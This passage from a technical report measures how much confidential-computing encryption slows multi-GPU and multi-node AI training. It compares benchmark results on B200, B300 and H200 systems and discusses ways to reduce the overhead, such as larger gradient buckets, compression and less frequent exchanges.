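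The slowdown was worse than it would be in a real training run because GPT-2 XL processed a single example per GPU in each step, which left little computation to overlap with the exchange, and because the emulated encryption had a high fixed overhead per operation. The team checked its emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode, but with only one GPU, so the check could not cover encryption between GPUs.

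#### Results on real hardware

Tests on newer machines show much smaller losses. The table converts the throughput losses from Verma and Drean into extra time per step. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by changing only a small set of added weights.

| Source | GPUs | Training job | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 8 B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13% |
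| Same | 8 B200 | Same model, 8-bit | 24% |
| Same | 8 B200 | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% |
| Same | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% |
| Same | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% |
| Same | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% |

The two sources disagree about the cause of the slowdown. The B200 paper attributes all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But the H200 also slowed down a lot, even though it belongs to the Hopper generation, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. Verma and Drean measured a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for each exchange between B300s and 9 to 13 microseconds between H200s, so NVLink encryption cannot explain most of the delay. Verma and Drean suspect setup work in NVIDIA's firmware. They also found that launching a program on a B300 took 26 microseconds instead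 of 7.4.

These percentages don't apply to the network between nodes, because NVLink is much faster than that network and its traffic doesn't pass through CPU memory. The losses would still occur inside each node of a larger cluster, in addition to any slowdown from encrypting the network. In the 70-billion-parameter example, 13 to 27% of the computation time would be 0.5 to 1.1 seconds per step, far more than the 7 milliseconds for encryption in the card.

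### What is known about several nodes

The closest published figure for traffic between confidential GPU nodes measures bandwidth rather than training speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) cites earlier work in which virtual machines with one H100 each were limited to 3 GB/s in confidential mode, versus 40 GB/s otherwise, because they had no RDMA or GPUDirect. The lower figure nearly matches the peak Yang and colleagues measured between CPU and GPU, which suggests that staging data between the two was the limit.

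The paper adds that the traffic would still need protection such as IPsec, and cites an overhead of up to 90% for it. IPsec's extra bytes take up only 1%, so the 90% figure probably reflects encryption in software.

Apart from the extra encryption, training software can already work without a direct path between GPU memory and the network card. According to *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), NVIDIA's communication library places its buffer in CPU memory when the network card cannot access GPU memory directly. The GPU copies data into the buffer, and a helper thread on the CPU instructs the card to send it by RDMA.

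Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck once training extends beyond one machine, but they did not test this. The B200 study did not measure transfers between nodes either. Computer architects have started to address communication bottlenecks in confidential distributed machine learning, for example in *SCALE* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

A useful test would run the same job on the same nodes four times: with neither protection, with network encryption alone, with confidential mode alone, and with both. Without the runs that use only one protection, nobody could tell whether a slowdown came from network encryption or confidential mode. The test would need several nodes and realistic batch sizes, and should report how much of the data exchange between nodes overlapped with computation.

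### Why inference figures don't answer the question

NVIDIA advertises that confidential computing runs at up to 98% of normal speed. The figure comes from its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which tested a 397-billion-parameter model answering requests on a B300 server. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on the number and length of requests.

Inference needs much less communication than training. Generating text moves only a few kilobytes per token between GPU and CPU. The GPUs also exchange activations over NVLink, but only for one new token per request at a time, and they can overlap much of that exchange with reads from their own memory. In the training example, each GPU must send 34.7 GB to another node in every step.

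In single-machine B200 tests with well-tuned software, a large mixture-of-experts model lost about 3% of its speed when answering requests on eight GPUs, while 16-bit training steps took 11 to 13% longer. Neither figure includes a network between nodes, where staging would cause the largest slowdown.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Developers can reduce the slowdown by sending fewer, larger messages. Lee and colleagues increased PyTorch's bucket size so that training GPT-2 XL required 9 transfers of 430 MB instead of 145 of 44 MB. Each transfer took only 60% longer to encrypt and authenticate, so the total time spent on encryption and authentication fell by about 90%. The slowdown on four GPUs dropped from 41.6 times to about 3 times. An even larger bucket was slower, because it saved only one more transfer while each transfer took much longer.

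Message size affects staging too. On the B200, transfers between CPU and GPU reached 4.93 GB/s with 256 KB messages, 7.21 GB/s with 1 MB and 9.41 GB/s with 16 MB. A ring of 128 nodes cuts each bucket into 128 chunks, so a 32 MB bucket produces 256 KB chunks. If the software copied each chunk separately, the staged exchange in the example would take 7.0 seconds. With 2 GB buckets, which produce 16 MB chunks, it would take 3.7 seconds. The GPUs would wait longer for the first bucket to fill, but 2 GB is about a ninth of each GPU's gradient, so most of the backward pass would still be available for overlap.

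Overlapping more of the copying with computation helps if the software can keep the GPU busy during a copy. In tests by Yang and colleagues, longer computations hid more of the copying time, though confidential mode made this harder. Some inference software now gives blocking copies to a separate CPU thread. On one B200, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without confidential mode. Training software could use the same method, but gradients are much larger than the tokens in that test, so encryption speed would still limit the gradient exchange.

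Developers can also exchange gradients less often. If each node processed twice as many tokens before an exchange, computation in the example would take 8.2 seconds and the exchange would take as long as before. At 10 GB/s in each direction, staging without overlap would then add 42% to the computation time instead of 85%. However, beyond some batch size, the model learns less per token.

A more drastic option is to let each node train its own copy of the model for many steps before the nodes average their weights. With one exchange every 100 steps, even the 11.5-second version would add about 0.1 seconds per step. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. The method works only for data parallelism, because pipeline stages and experts need each other's results within every step.

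Compressing the gradients reduces the amount of data to encrypt and send. Using 8 bits per number instead of 16 would cut the staged exchange from 3.5 to 1.7 seconds, and it could then run entirely during the backward pass. Rounding loses some information, but the software can save the rounding error and add it to the next gradient.

Using 8-bit numbers only for the arithmetic does not have this benefit. In the B200 tests, it increased the slowdown caused by confidential mode from 13% to 24%. The paper's explanation is that the exchanges stay the same size, so they take up a larger share of a shorter step. But the 8-bit run was slightly slower than the 16-bit one even without confidential mode, so this may not be the full explanation.

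### The saving from adding gradients in switches

End-to-end encryption also rules out in-network addition such as NVIDIA's SHARP, because the switches must read the gradients to add them. With SHARP, each GPU sends its gradient once and receives the sum once, which takes about half as long as a ring exchange. In the example, SHARP would cut the exchange from 0.71 seconds to 0.36.

If communication does not overlap with computation, losing the time saved by adding gradients in the switches makes each step about 8% longer, roughly 50 times the slowdown from the extra bytes that encryption adds. If the GPUs can run the whole ring exchange during the backward pass, this loss does not lengthen the step. Clusters whose switches cannot add gradients also avoid this slowdown, because they never had the saving.
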